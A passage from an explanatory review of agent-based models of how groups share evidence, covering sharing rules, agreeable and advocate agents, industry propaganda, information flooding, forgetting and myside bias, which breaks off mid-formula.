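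Limited time is usually a reason to share the best argument first, which supports part of the impact rule, but it is a poor reason to keep repeating that argument. Most messages from NormAN's impact sharers repeat something that every listener already knows, and these agents send as many messages as random sharers do, so they save no effort. Moving on to the second-best argument, or stopping, would make better use of listeners' time.

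Assaad and Hahn also conjecture that any kind of limited sharing will prevent full convergence on sparse networks. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own results, because random and recency sharers also send just one item at a time, and they converged even when each had only two neighbours. The harm comes from never sending certain items. A limit on message size only slows convergence, though time may run out before the group gets there.

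Schöppl, Hahn, Assaad and two colleagues are more critical of this kind of selection in *Revisiting Norms of Scientific Assertion with Veritistic Social Epistemology*. SCOOP, a Dutch research programme on cooperation, lists the paper as under review at the journal *Synthese* and gives only its abstract. The paper starts from the everyday norm that it is misleading to share a selection of evidence that doesn't represent what you think. If you believe a restaurant is bad and tell a friend only that the desserts are excellent, you mislead them even if the desserts are excellent. This norm seems to imply that scientists should also choose which evidence to report in the light of what they believe about the conclusion.

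Schöppl and colleagues argue from simulations that choosing which evidence to share by one's belief in the hypothesis "tends to undermine collective inquiry" for plausible problems and distributions of evidence. For example, a scientist who doubts that a drug works may have run one trial in which it did. If she leaves that trial out because it doesn't fit her overall view, her colleagues may have no other way to learn the result, and they can't weigh it against evidence of their own that she has never seen.

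In their view, scientists should instead choose what to share by features of the evidence itself, based on how they want to balance speed and accuracy. The abstract doesn't give the features or the effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how widely the result applies. Suppose, for example, that an agent holds one strong item and nine weak ones. Under the random rule, each item takes ten messages on average to be sent. If the agent instead sends the strong item half of the time and divides the other half equally among the weak ones, the strong item takes two messages on average and each weak one takes eighteen. Listeners get most of the way to the right belief sooner, but wait longer for the weak evidence.

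Selecting by strength avoids the impact rule's problem only if every item has some chance, however small, of being sent next. An agent that always sends its strongest item, whichever side it supports, will keep sending the same item forever. In the line of four agents, agent 2 would still send A every time, because a ratio of 9 is slightly stronger than a ratio of 1/8.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, and Assaad and Hahn co-wrote both papers. Sharing your best argument can be reasonable for one speaker with one chance to speak, but it is a bad policy for everyone to follow throughout a discussion. The case against it is strongest when the evidence is mixed and people have few contacts, and weak when nearly all the evidence points the same way.

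### What a deadline could change

Assaad and Hahn let their agents talk until nothing changed. This is the right test of whether a rule ever spreads all the evidence, but it favours slow, thorough rules. Juries and medical teams have to stop at some point, and a rule that is certain to succeed in the long run may not have succeeded by then.

Ann and Bob's three items from the previous section, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 1/5, show how much this could matter. Suppose that a speaker knows all three, so that its belief is the optimal posterior of 0.706, and talks to a listener who knows nothing and starts at 0.5. An impact sharer sends the item with a ratio of 4. The listener's belief goes to 0.80 and stays there, which is an error of 0.094. Under the random rule, the listener may at first hear only the opposing item and drop to 0.17. The typical error, computed as the root mean square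 over all the ways the conversation could go, falls like this:

| Messages sent | Typical error, random rule | Error, impact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.170 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.094 |

The random rule takes eight messages to catch up with the impact rule, so the impact rule is better for shorter conversations, at least with this evidence and a speaker who already knows all of it. Speakers who know only part of the evidence may favor the wrong conclusion, and then their best argument moves listeners toward it.

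There is some evidence about groups with a deadline. When Schöppl and Hahn stopped 20 agents after 25 rounds in the Vole world, impact sharers were much further from the optimal posterior than random sharers. Those agents had only a handful of items to share. With more items, the random rule would need longer to pull ahead, since Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl found in *Flooding the Zone* that the time random sharers need to spread everything grows in proportion to the number of items. There is still no comparison of all three rules in the same worlds at several deadlines, with error measured against both the optimal posterior and the truth. Such a comparison could show when the random rule overtakes the impact rule, and whether the recency rule is too slow to be useful in a short discussion.

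Assaad and Hahn's agents also have a fixed stock of ten items, which they never forget. The random rule works badly when new results keep coming in, as they do in research. Suppose an agent finds one new item and sends one message in every round. By round 100, there is a 49% chance that it has never sent the item it found in round 50, because each new discovery makes every older one less likely to be picked. Under the recency rule, the agent sends a new item at once with a probability of 0.9. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad gave agents new evidence in each of 100 rounds and had them pass on the latest item, but he compared this with sharing opinions, not with the random or impact rule. With a steady supply of evidence, the recency rule might well beat the random rule, even though the random rule was faster in the murder case.

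## What happens when agents share to please, to persuade or to mislead?

Under the random, recency and impact rules, speakers ignore who is listening, but people often choose what to share with their audience in mind. A guest may keep quiet about a fact that would annoy the host, and a tobacco company may publicise the one study that found no harm. Researchers have built several such motives into sharing rules. In all the simulations below, agents share only true items, so any damage comes from how they choose among them.

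### Agreeable agents

Schöppl and Hahn study agreeable agents, which try to avoid friction. An agreeable agent remembers whether the last item it heard from a neighbour counted for or against the hypothesis, and replies with a random item that supports the same side. In a conversation between two agents, it can always reply because it can repeat what it has just heard.

Ann and Bob's three items show what this does. Ann holds item 1, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and Bob holds items 2 and 3, with ratios of 3 and 1/5. The optimal posterior is 0.706. If both are agreeable and they take turns, the result depends on the first message:

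| First message | Evidence they exchange from then on | Ann's final belief | Bob's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sends item 1 | Only items for the hypothesis | 0.923 | 0.706 |
| Bob sends item 2 | Only items for the hypothesis | 0.923 | 0.706 |
| Bob sends item 3 | Only items against the hypothesis | 0.444 | 0.375 |

In the first two cases, Bob knows about item 3 all along but never mentions it because Ann has been arguing the other way. In the third, Ann keeps item 1 to herself for the same reason, and both end up doubting a hypothesis that the evidence supports.

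Schöppl and Hahn again had 20 agents discuss the Vole case for 25 rounds, each starting with one item of evidence. They raised the share of agreeable agents from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 100 runs at each step. In some runs, agents talked in pairs and could tell each neighbour something different. In others, they broadcast one item to all their neighbours, and an agreeable agent followed the direction most of its neighbours had last taken.

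They also varied how the agents chose among suitable items. In a population of impact sharers, an agreeable agent sends its strongest suitable item when the required direction matches its own view, and its weakest when it has to contradict that view.

| Population | Conversation | Effect of adding agreeable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random sharers | Pairwise | Error and polarization rise from a low level |
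| Random sharers | Broadcast | Error rises even more, polarization much less |
| Impact sharers | Pairwise | Error and polarization start high and get considerably worse |
| Impact sharers | Broadcast | A much weaker effect |

In pairwise talk, an agreeable agent who sits between a believer and a doubter tells each of them something that fits their view, so evidence from one side doesn't reach the other through it. Impact sharers still confront each other when they disagree, but agreeable agents don't, which is why their pairwise results are so poor.

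Broadcasting works differently from pairwise talk because an agent sends everyone the same message. If more agents happen to share evidence against the hypothesis early on, agreeable agents do the same, which enlarges the majority and draws in more of them. Across the whole network, agents gradually stop sharing evidence for the hypothesis. In pairwise talk, an agent might settle on favourable evidence with one neighbour and unfavourable evidence with another, so it has a better chance of hearing some of both.

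A cascade of this kind can raise error while keeping polarization low, because everyone hears the same one-sided selection. Suppose half of a group knows only Ann and Bob's two favourable items and the other half knows only the unfavourable one. Their beliefs are 0.92 and 0.17, so polarization is 0.38 and mean error against the optimal posterior is 0.41. If everyone knew only the unfavourable item, polarization would fall to 0 but mean error would rise to 0.54. Mean error would be 0.22 if everyone knew only the favourable items, so the 
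error depends heavily on which side gets the early lead. Schöppl and Hahn compare the combination of high error and low polarization to a filter bubble.

Their explanation of the mild effect on impact sharers who broadcast is less convincing. They point out that an agent with a majority behind it will send disagreeable items to a dissenting neighbour, and that the first majority is usually right because each agent's first item is more likely than not to point towards the truth. But both points also apply to random sharers, whose error rose steeply. Perhaps politeness does less additional harm to impact sharers because they already withhold much of their evidence.

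The hypothesis was true in every run, although the agents' prior for it was only about 0.3. Schöppl and Hahn acknowledge that a mismatch like this increases error and polarization, but they report that agreeable agents have the same relative effect without it. They also cite research suggesting that people who avoid open disagreement overestimate how much they agree, so a polite group might be more divided than it looks. Asking everyone to be blunter may not help, since people tend to leave discussions they find hostile, and the group then loses their evidence.

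### Advocates and diplomats

Chest-clinic doctors all want a correct diagnosis, but members of a hiring committee may want different things from a candidate, in which case even complete information won't make them agree. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) models a group like this, with six agents choosing between options A, B and C. For three of them, the α agents, A is the best option and B the worst. For the other three, the β agents, B is the best and A the worst. C is second best for everyone.

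The agents don't know their own interests at first and have to learn them from arguments. There are 90 arguments, 30 for each option, and each agent starts with 15 drawn at random. An argument has a weight, and an agent values an option at the sum of the weights of the arguments it has heard for it. This is plain addition, without Bayes' rule. An agent that has heard everything arrives at these values:

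| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| α agents | 1 + *d* | 1 − *d* | 1 |
| β agents | 1 − *d* | 1 + *d* | 1 |

The number *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two subgroups' interests diverge. At *d* = 0.2, an agent's best option is worth 1.5 times as much to that agent as its worst option, and at *d* = 0.6 it is worth four times as much.

In each round, one random agent sends one argument to another. Advocates argue for what they currently like best, though not every time. An advocate picks option *o* with probability

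*p*(*o*) = exp(2*q*ₒ) / [exp(2*q*_A) + exp(2*q*_B) + exp(2*q*_C)]

where *q* is the value it currently assigns to each option. It then uses a similar formula to pick an argument, with stronger ones more likely. Diplomats do the same, except that they first strike out the option that the listener currently likes least. The agents can see each other's rankings but not each other's arguments.

The discussion ends when all six prefer the same option, or when no further argument could lead them to agree. Complete information always divides the group, so any consensus must come before everyone is fully informed. Stein and colleagues call this an ill-informed consensus.

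For example, let *d* be 0.6, and suppose that every agent has heard 75% of the case for C but only 40% of the cases for A and B. An α agent values C at 0.75, A at 0.64 (0.4 × 1.6) and B at 0.16. A β agent also ranks C first, so all six agree without anyone lying or compromising, and the meeting ends. If they had continued until everyone had heard the full case for each option, the α agents would have valued A at 1.6 and C at 1, the β agents would have valued B at 1.6 and C at 1, and the two groups would have disagreed.

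Stein and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions for each combination of style and divergence. These are the shares that ended in consensus:

| | Low divergence (*d* = 0.2) | High divergence (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests are similar, pushy advocates nearly always agree and diplomats rarely do. Diplomats agree more often than pushy advocates when interests diverge sharply, as one would expect.

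The agents' initial beliefs explain this. At low divergence, their first preferences depend largely on which arguments they happened to draw. If several of them like A by chance, advocates will argue for it to everyone, and the early lead can grow into a consensus even though A is the worst option for half the group. A β agent prefers A to B only if it has heard more than (1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*) times as much of the case for A as of the case for B. This threshold is 1.5 at *d* = 0.2, which an agent can easily exceed by chance, but 4 at *d* = 0.6.

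With diplomats, a single dissenter can block an early lead. If one member ranks A last, no diplomat will argue for A to that member, and at low divergence most options have someone who ranks them last. At high divergence, the α agents mostly start out with B in last place and the β agents with A. Diplomats therefore talk about C when they meet someone from the other subgroup, and C often wins. Their success declines again above *d* = 0.6, probably because C has to overcome a larger gap. An α agent prefers C to A only if it has heard more than 1 + *d* times as much of the case for C as of the case for A.

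Stein and colleagues tested this explanation by changing other features of the model. When more arguments circulated, agents started out better informed about their own interests, and diplomats reached consensus more often and advocates less often. Larger groups had the opposite effect because each member started with fewer arguments. Mixed groups mostly fell between all-diplomat and all-advocate groups. But at moderate divergence, groups of four advocates and two diplomats did better than either, because the diplomats brought up C and the advocates pressed it even on agents who disliked it.

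The formula for choosing an option produces surprisingly weak preferences. At *d* = 0.2, an α agent that holds a sixth of the case for each option would argue for A only 36% of the time, for C 33% and for B 31%. Early leads seem to need a stronger preference than this to reinforce themselves, so anyone rebuilding the model should check how the published program scales the weights.

A high rate of consensus isn't necessarily good. Stein and colleagues decline to say whether consensus is better than disagreement, because a group facing a natural disaster may need a quick decision, whatever it is, while trading partners who disagree can often look for someone else. Their result also depends on the group stopping the first time everyone agrees, and they leave open whether real groups notice that moment or keep talking.

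### Replies that fit the conversation

NormAN's impact sharers constantly repeat arguments that their neighbours have already accepted, which someone trying to persuade a colleague would not usually do. Assaad and colleagues therefore gave agents a record of what they and each neighbour had already told one another, and added two sharing rules that use it. Under argue-random, an agent sends a random item that has not yet come up between the two. Under argue-best, it sends the item that would help its side most, given what has already come up, and stays silent if it has none left.

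Which argument is best depends on the record. In the chest clinic, an impact sharer would leave out a recent visit to Asia, because it matters only alongside an abnormal X-ray. Under argue-best, a doubter can reply with the visit once someone has mentioned the X-ray.

Assaad and colleagues tried four rules on six agents in a ring who discussed the clinic for 20 rounds. Each agent started with a different one of the six available facts:

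| Rule | Does all the evidence reach everyone? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | All reach the optimal posterior |
| Argue-random | Yes | All reach it much faster |
| Impact | No | Least exchange and the largest differences in belief |
| Argue-best | No | More exchange and smaller differences |

The gain in speed from argue-random comes from avoiding repetition. An agent that knows all six facts needs 14.7 random messages on average to send each of them at least once, but at most six if it never repeats itself.

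Argue-best solves only part of the impact rule's problem. In the line of four agents from the previous section, agent 4 never heard argument B and stayed at 0.27. With a record of the conversation, its neighbour would send A and then B, bringing agent 4 to the optimal posterior of 0.53. Agent 1, at the other end, would still be stuck at 0.96. Its only neighbour knows both arguments against the hypothesis but slightly favours the hypothesis, so it stops sharing once the two arguments in favour have been shared. The record prevents wasted messages, but agents still don't share evidence against the view they favour. Assaad and colleagues offer the simulation as an illustration, using one small network and one world, and it doesn't show how large these differences usually are.

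### Industry agents in a scientific community

Agreeable agents and advocates harm the group's beliefs unintentionally. Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* models agents whose research serves a company's interests. They never falsify results, but they influence others in one of two ways, which Schöppl calls obfuscating and misleading.

An obfuscating agent studies whatever is likely to be least informative. For each possible test, it calculates how much closer to the truth the result would bring someone on average:

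expected value = expected closeness to the truth after the result − closeness before it

If a patient has cancer, for example, closeness to the truth is the belief in cancer, which starts at 0.055. Learning that the patient smokes, as about 91% of cancer patients do, would raise the belief to 0.10, and learning that the patient doesn't smoke would lower it to 0.01. The expected belief after asking about smoking is therefore about 0.092, a gain of 0.037. Asking whether the patient has been to Asia gains nothing, so an obfuscating agent asks that first.

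A misleading agent has access to all the evidence that points to the wrong conclusion, and it shares only that evidence. For example, if a patient has cancer but is not short of breath, the agent will report that the patient is breathing easily.

Schöppl placed 30 agents on a small-world network, in a world with nine tests, three of them uninformative. The ordinary agents shared at random. Each had a 10% chance of starting with an item and, if it had none, a 1% chance of finding one in each round. Schöppl then made a quarter of the agents either obfuscating or misleading, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 100 rounds.

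Without industry agents, mean error against the optimal posterior started at about a third and had mostly disappeared after 60 to 70 rounds. Obfuscating agents raised both error and polarization from about round 10, and neither had quite recovered by round 100. In one run, two of the three uninformative tests dominated the early conversation, and error rose before it fell. Misleading agents did more harm, roughly doubling mean error between rounds 10 and 50, even though about 20% of the runs contained no misleading evidence for them to share.

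Some of that doubling probably occurs because the misleading agents hold every misleading item from the first round, while the 22 or so ordinary agents start with only about two items between them and find a new one roughly every five rounds. A version in which the misleading agents had to search as slowly as everyone else would show how much harm selective publication does without this head start. Schöppl's averages also include the misleading agents' own beliefs.

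The group still recovers eventually, because the set of tests is finite. The misleading results are part of the evidence the group needs, since an ideal reasoner would want to know them too, but the industry agents share them too early and too often. Schöppl regards this as a best case, because the model leaves out that real companies can keep generating results and that successful researchers attract more funding and attention.

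However, the model is pessimistic in one respect, because its agents reason perfectly about each item but don't consider why they are hearing it. If a company tells you about two tests and you know it ran nine, its silence about the other seven is also evidence.

Obfuscation can also mislead more directly than Schöppl's averages suggest. In the chest clinic, tuberculosis is uninformative about lung cancer on its own, so an obfuscating agent would readily investigate it. But if a patient has both diseases, a true report of tuberculosis cancels the evidence for lung cancer from an abnormal X-ray. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a historical parallel in which the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research, which convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The research helped the industry by pointing to a cause other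 than smoking.

### Policy makers who see only real results

Weatherall and colleagues built an earlier model of the tobacco industry's strategy, using a bandit model, in which agents learn which of two actions works better by trying them. Treatment A is known to succeed half the time. Treatment B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the agents don't initially know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Scientists who favour B run trials of it and share their results. Policy makers start out sceptical of B and run no trials, but they listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

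A propagandist who wants policy makers to prefer A watches all the scientists. In every round, the propagandist forwards to the policy makers each study in which B happened to fail more often than it succeeded. The propagandist doesn't interfere with the scientists, who usually become nearly certain that B is better, but in many of the simulations the policy makers become nearly certain that A is better.

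Only the number of successes minus the number of failures affects the policy makers' odds. Ten trials of B give 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures on average, so each scientist a policy maker listens to contributes one net success per round. But 26% of ten-trial studies have more failures than successes, and these give the propagandist an average of 0.79 net failures per scientist per round, or nearly 16 from 20 scientists. A policy maker therefore has to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

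The size of the studies matters enormously:

| Trials per study | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Scientists a policy maker must hear, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | More than 20 |
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1 |

These figures assume that every scientist is testing B and that a policy maker counts a study twice after hearing about it from both its author and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as a way to represent the effect of repetition. When they removed it, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. Without double counting, 9 scientists rather than 16 would be enough in the ten-trial case.

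More research does not necessarily help policy makers. If they can follow only ten scientists, doubling the number of scientists from 20 to 40 gives them no more good information directly, but it gives the propagandist twice as many misleading studies to forward. A long scientific debate also helps a propagandist who is winning, because each round produces more studies to forward.

The company can instead pay for its own trials and publish only the failures. Its best strategy is then to make each study as small as possible. A single study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and be useless to the company, whereas 1,000 studies with one trial each would yield about 450 reports of failure. In this version, independent scientists always help, because the company isn't using their results. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that forwarding other people's studies is often more effective,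 particularly in a large field with small studies. It is also cheaper and harder to detect.

Even a journalist with no agenda can have a similar effect. Weatherall and colleagues model a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, in the spirit of the fairness doctrine that American broadcasters had to follow from 1949 to 1987. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but never faster than those who saw two random results, and often much more slowly. With ten-trial studies, a typical favourable result has 3.55 more successes than failures, and a typical unfavourable one has 3.03 more failures than successes. A balanced pair therefore contributes about 0.5 net successes, while two random results contribute 2, so balance makes learning about four times slower in this case.

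The two models of industry influence have different long-run results. Schöppl's scientists recover because they eventually exhaust a fixed set of tests, while the bandit model's policy makers may never recover, since chance keeps producing new misleading studies. The bandit model suits repeated trials of one drug, where it makes sense to count successes. Schöppl argues that this model is too simple for most other research, in which findings are of different kinds and affect how other findings should be interpreted. Neither model is complete for a question such as whether smoking causes cancer, which involved animal experiments, patient records and chemistry.

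Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't prove that the tobacco industry's campaign worked, but they think the historical record and the simulations together make a strong case that it did. Based on their model, they recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, combining small studies before publication, and consulting as many scientists as possible. Policy makers could also compare each source's results with everyone else's, because a source that reports only failures will eventually look suspicious.

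### Flooding the zone

Propagandists can mislead people without having evidence for their own side. They can "flood the zone", which means adding so much irrelevant or distracting material to a discussion that people have trouble finding what matters. Authoritarian governments do this to bury unfavourable news, and well-meaning people can do it by accident when they pass on poor information.

In *Flooding the Zone*, Hahn and colleagues measure how much irrelevant information slows a group of perfect reasoners. Ten agents stand in a ring, each with four neighbours, and share one random item in every round. There are ten relevant items and between 0 and 90 irrelevant ones. The irrelevant items never change anyone's belief, but agents pass them on like any others. The time until everyone knew all ten relevant items rose linearly with the number of irrelevant ones.

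Hahn and colleagues also ran simulations without irrelevant items in which they lowered the chance that an agent speaks. The delays followed the same pattern. An agent that holds 10 relevant and 90 irrelevant items sends something relevant in one message out of ten, and which relevant item it sends is still random. For its listeners, this is the same as an agent that holds only the relevant items and speaks in one round out of ten. More generally, with *r* relevant and *f* irrelevant items,

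effective chance of speaking = *r* / (*r* + *f*)

The equivalence is only approximate early in a discussion, when agents hold few items and some may have nothing but irrelevant ones. For an agent that already holds everything, the consequences are as follows:

| Irrelevant items | Effective chance of speaking | Average wait for a given relevant item | Chance that it is still unsent after 50 rounds |
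|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 rounds | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 20 rounds | 8% |
| 40 | 20% | 50 rounds | 36% |
| 90 | 10% | 100 rounds | 61% |

Given unlimited time, random sharers would still all reach the optimal posterior. But elections and referendums set a deadline for discussion, and even without one the public moves on to other topics. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the discussion after 50 rounds, groups with more irrelevant items held beliefs further from the truth and disagreed more. This happened because some agents hadn't yet heard all the relevant evidence, even though none had accepted anything false or refused to listen.

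Irrelevant items delay discussion more in larger networks. Hahn and colleagues increased the group from 10 to 50 agents while still giving each item to only one agent at the start. This slowed the discussion even without a flood of irrelevant items, and each irrelevant item added a longer delay. In a ring where each agent has four neighbours, an item is at most three steps from any agent if there are 10 agents, but up to 13 steps away if there are 50. Irrelevant items lengthen the wait at every step, so their effect grows with distance. More links per agent shortened the delays, but the time still rose linearly with the number of irrelevant items. Small-world and random networks gave broadly similar results.

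By default, these agents can also take in everything their neighbours send in a round, however much of it is irrelevant, so flooding hinders them only when they share. People have to spend time on a message before they know that it is irrelevant, which probably makes flooding more effective in practice.

Agents could defend against a flood of irrelevant items by being more selective about what they pass on. An impact sharer ignores such items as long as it has any evidence for its side, so flooding should barely slow it down. But as Hahn and colleagues point out, agents can select only from the evidence they have, and selecting by strength brings back the impact rule's own problems.

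## What if agents forget evidence or interpret it differently?

NormAN's agents disagree only when they hold different evidence, so sharing more of it would resolve any disagreement. But people also forget evidence and argue about what it means.

### Arguments that drop out of memory

Mäs and Flache give their agents a limited memory. Each argument counts as +1 or −1, and an agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it still has in mind. An agent with four arguments for a proposal and two against has an opinion of (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33. An interaction goes like this:

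1. The program picks a listener at random.
2. It picks a speaker, favouring agents whose opinions are close to the listener's.
3. The speaker passes on one of the arguments it has in mind, each with equal chance.
4. That argument becomes the listener's most recent one. If it is new to the listener, the listener forgets its oldest argument.

The second step represents homophily, the tendency to interact with like-minded people. The chance that listener *i* hears from speaker *j* is proportional to

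(1 − |*oᵢ* − *oⱼ*| / 2)ʰ

where *o* is an opinion and *h* is the strength of homophily. At *h* = 0 all speakers are equally likely. At *h* = 3, a listener at +1 is eight times as likely to hear from another agent at +1 as from one at 0, and it never hears from an agent at −1.

In one run of this model with 100 agents and very strong homophily (*h* = 9), the group started in complete agreement and split in two, even though agents in the model never dislike each other or move away from anyone's opinion. Each agent began with five arguments for and five against, so all opinions were 0, but different agents had different arguments. By chance, some agents learned a new argument in favour and forgot one against, which moved them to +0.2. They then listened mostly to others near +0.2. An agent at +0.2 has six favourable arguments and four unfavourable ones, so it passes on a favourable one 60% of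 the time. An agent at +0.6 does so 80% of the time. Agents that had drifted the other way pulled each other down in the same way. After 30,000 interactions, nearly everyone was at +1 or −1, in two camps of about equal size. The camps then had no chance of talking to each other, and neither had any opposing arguments left to pass on.

Groups split only when homophily is strong. Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations at each strength of homophily (*h*), with 20 agents who each remembered six of the 40 arguments in circulation. Every run below *h* = 3 ended in consensus. Only one run split at *h* = 3, and splits became more common at higher values. Shorter memories also made splits more likely, because agents forgot counterarguments sooner. Mäs and Flache doubt that homophily alone is strong enough to explain the growing American divide on issues such as abortion.

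NormAN's recency rule affects only what an agent says, so it delays agreement but doesn't change what the group finally agrees on. In Mäs and Flache's model, recency determines what an agent remembers, and an argument is lost permanently once everyone has forgotten it. Suppose only one agent knows an argument, which it has just learned. If it speaks as often as it listens, and everything it hears is new, it has about a 40% chance of forgetting the argument before passing it on.

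Groups that reach consensus also lose arguments. The runs that ended in consensus stopped only when all 20 agents had the same six arguments in mind, so the group had lost the other 34. It might agree on +0.33, or even on +1, although the 40 arguments together balance exactly. Mäs and Flache point out that without forgetting, repeated exchange would give everyone all the arguments and a moderate opinion.

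### Choosing what to forget

An agent that forgets its oldest argument ignores how good that argument is. *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) compares three other ways to manage a full memory. Each of the 50 agents can remember seven of the 500 reasons in the simulated world. Reasons differ in strength, and an agent's belief is the total strength of the reasons it remembers for a claim minus the total against. At each step, one agent announces a random reason to everyone, so homophily plays no part. In half the simulations, every agent also receives a random reason from the world at each step.

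| What an agent forgets when its memory is full | Discussion only | Discussion and new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unlimited memory) | Agreement after about 61,000 steps | Agreement after about 370 steps |
| A random reason | Agreement after about 3,600 steps | Beliefs keep wandering, without camps |
| The weakest reason | Agreement after about 800 steps | Agreement after 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against its own view | No agreement in about 95% of runs | No agreement in any of 1,000 runs |

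Only the last policy polarizes the group. Agents using it forget supporting reasons only when they have no opposing ones left, so each side gradually collects the strongest reasons for its own view. New evidence widens the split because both sides then have more strong reasons to collect. After 200 steps, the average beliefs of the two camps were about 60 units apart with new evidence and 35 without it, where a typical reason has a strength of 1. Larger memories reduced polarization but didn't eliminate it. When agents could remember 50 of the 100 reasons, 68% of groups still polarized through discussion alone, and 82% did with new evidence.

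The groups that agreed weren't necessarily right. A rough calculation from these settings suggests that the seven strongest of the 500 reasons favour the same side as the full set only about 65% of the time, compared with about 54% for seven random reasons. Agents that forget the weakest reason therefore agree quickly, but often on the side that the full evidence opposes.

Singer and colleagues argue that the polarizing policy is nonetheless rational for agents with limited memories. In their example, Ada can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and 6 and 8 against it, so she disbelieves it by 1. She then hears another reason for it, of strength 5, and the five reasons together favour the claim by 4. If she forgets the weakest reason, the one she just heard, she goes back to disbelieving the claim, even though she has just seen that her fuller evidence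 supports it. If she instead forgets the weakest reason against the claim, she keeps the conclusion that the five reasons together support.

However, she then believes the claim much too strongly. Without the opposing reason of strength 6, she favours it by 10, when the five reasons together favour it by only 4. Forgetting a reason shifts the balance by that reason's strength, so forgetting the weakest one distorts the balance least. Ada is off by 5 if she forgets the new reason and by 6 if she forgets the opposing one.

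Singer and colleagues discuss a more awkward case that a reviewer suggested. Cada can remember seven reasons and favours a claim by 1. When Cada hears another reason for the claim, of strength 0.5, Cada has to forget an opposing reason of strength 6 and ends up favouring the claim by 7.5. Singer and colleagues reply that coherence is only one virtue among several, and they tested two softer policies. Under the first, agents protected their own side's reasons only when they were already fairly convinced, and 68% of groups still polarized without new evidence and 88% with it. Under the second, agents counted their own side's reasons double when deciding what to forget, and 49% of groups polarized without new evidence and 84% with it. So polarization doesn't depend on the extreme version of the policy, but this doesn't show that the softer versions are rational.

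The essay *Polarization Is Not Standard Bayesian* raises a general problem for rational explanations of polarization. Standard Bayesians can't expect their beliefs to shift in a particular direction, because they should already have adjusted for any shift they expected. But an agent that knows it will keep forgetting opposing reasons can expect to become more convinced of its current view. It could correct for this by treating the reasons it remembers as a biased sample, or by remembering how convinced it was before it forgot anything. Singer and colleagues' agents can do neither, since their beliefs depend only on the reasons they still remember.

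The policy stops such agents from returning to a view they have just seen outweighed, but it makes them predictably overconfident, so the claim that it is fully rational seems too strong. The weaker claim still holds that a group can polarize even when its members give every new reason its full weight when they first receive it.

### Overrating arguments for one's own side

People often don't give new arguments their full weight. Psychologists call this myside bias when people overrate arguments for what they already believe and underrate arguments against it. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, model it by distorting the likelihood ratio before an agent applies Bayes' rule. If *o* is the agent's current odds and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias, then

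perceived ratio = true ratio × (1 + *o*ᵞ) / 2, if *o* is at least 1

perceived ratio = true ratio × 2 / (1 + (1/*o*)ᵞ), if *o* is below 1

odds after the argument = odds before × perceived ratio

For example, an agent with a belief of 0.8, or odds of 4, and a bias of 0.5 multiplies every argument's ratio by 1.5. An opposing argument with a ratio of 1/4 lowers its belief to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Even an irrelevant argument, with a ratio of 1, raises its belief to 0.86. An undecided agent has no bias, and the bias grows as the agent becomes more certain.

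Baccini and colleagues offer a rational justification. An argument prompts the agent to check whether the claim fits its background beliefs, and a good fit is some evidence for the claim. This is plausible for a single argument, but the agent repeats the check for each new argument and seems to count the same good fit as new evidence each time.

The bias also means that agents with the same evidence can disagree if they hear it in different orders. Ann and Bob's three items, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 1/5, together support a belief of 0.706. Suppose that both now hear all three, with a bias of 0.5. If Ann hears them in the order 4, 3, 1/5, she ends at 0.90. If Bob hears them in the order 1/5, 4, 3, he ends at 0.55.

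Baccini and colleagues simulated discussions in groups of 11 to 501 members. Members started with random beliefs, but each group's average always leaned towards the truth. At each turn, a random member gave an argument for the side it favoured. Before discussion, the majority was right in about 84% of groups. After discussion between unbiased members, it was right in 65% of groups of 11 and 52% of groups of 501.

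When all members were equally biased, discussion still made majorities less accurate. In small groups a strong bias reduced this loss of accuracy, but only because fewer members changed their minds. Bias helped more when members who started out right were more biased than those who started out wrong, because the correct members kept their view and persuaded the others. When the members who started out wrong were more biased, groups did worse than unbiased ones.

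These results are weaker evidence about discussion and group size than they seem, because in this model arguments for the false answer are as strong and as easy to find as arguments for the true one. The arguments therefore carry no information about the truth, unlike NormAN's evidence, and discussion can do little except disrupt correct starting beliefs. Larger groups also start out more evenly divided. By a rough calculation, about 60% of members are right at the start in a group of 11, compared with 51.5% in a group of 501. These figures are close to the shares of unbiased groups that end with a correct majority, as expected if the first few speakers largely decide the outcome. Baccini and colleagues also attribute the effect of size to early speakers.

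### Distrusting evidence from people who disagree

An agent may also judge evidence by who reports it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models agents that treat evidence as uncertain when it comes from agents whose beliefs differ from their own. The agents choose between treatments A and B, as in the bandit model of the tobacco industry's strategy, and B is again slightly better. Agents who think B is better test it and share their results with everyone. The others stay with A and learn about B only from those results.

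The agents update by Jeffrey conditionalization, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. If distrust grows in proportion to disagreement, the rule simplifies to

new belief = *w* × old belief + (1 − *w*) × belief if the evidence is taken at face value

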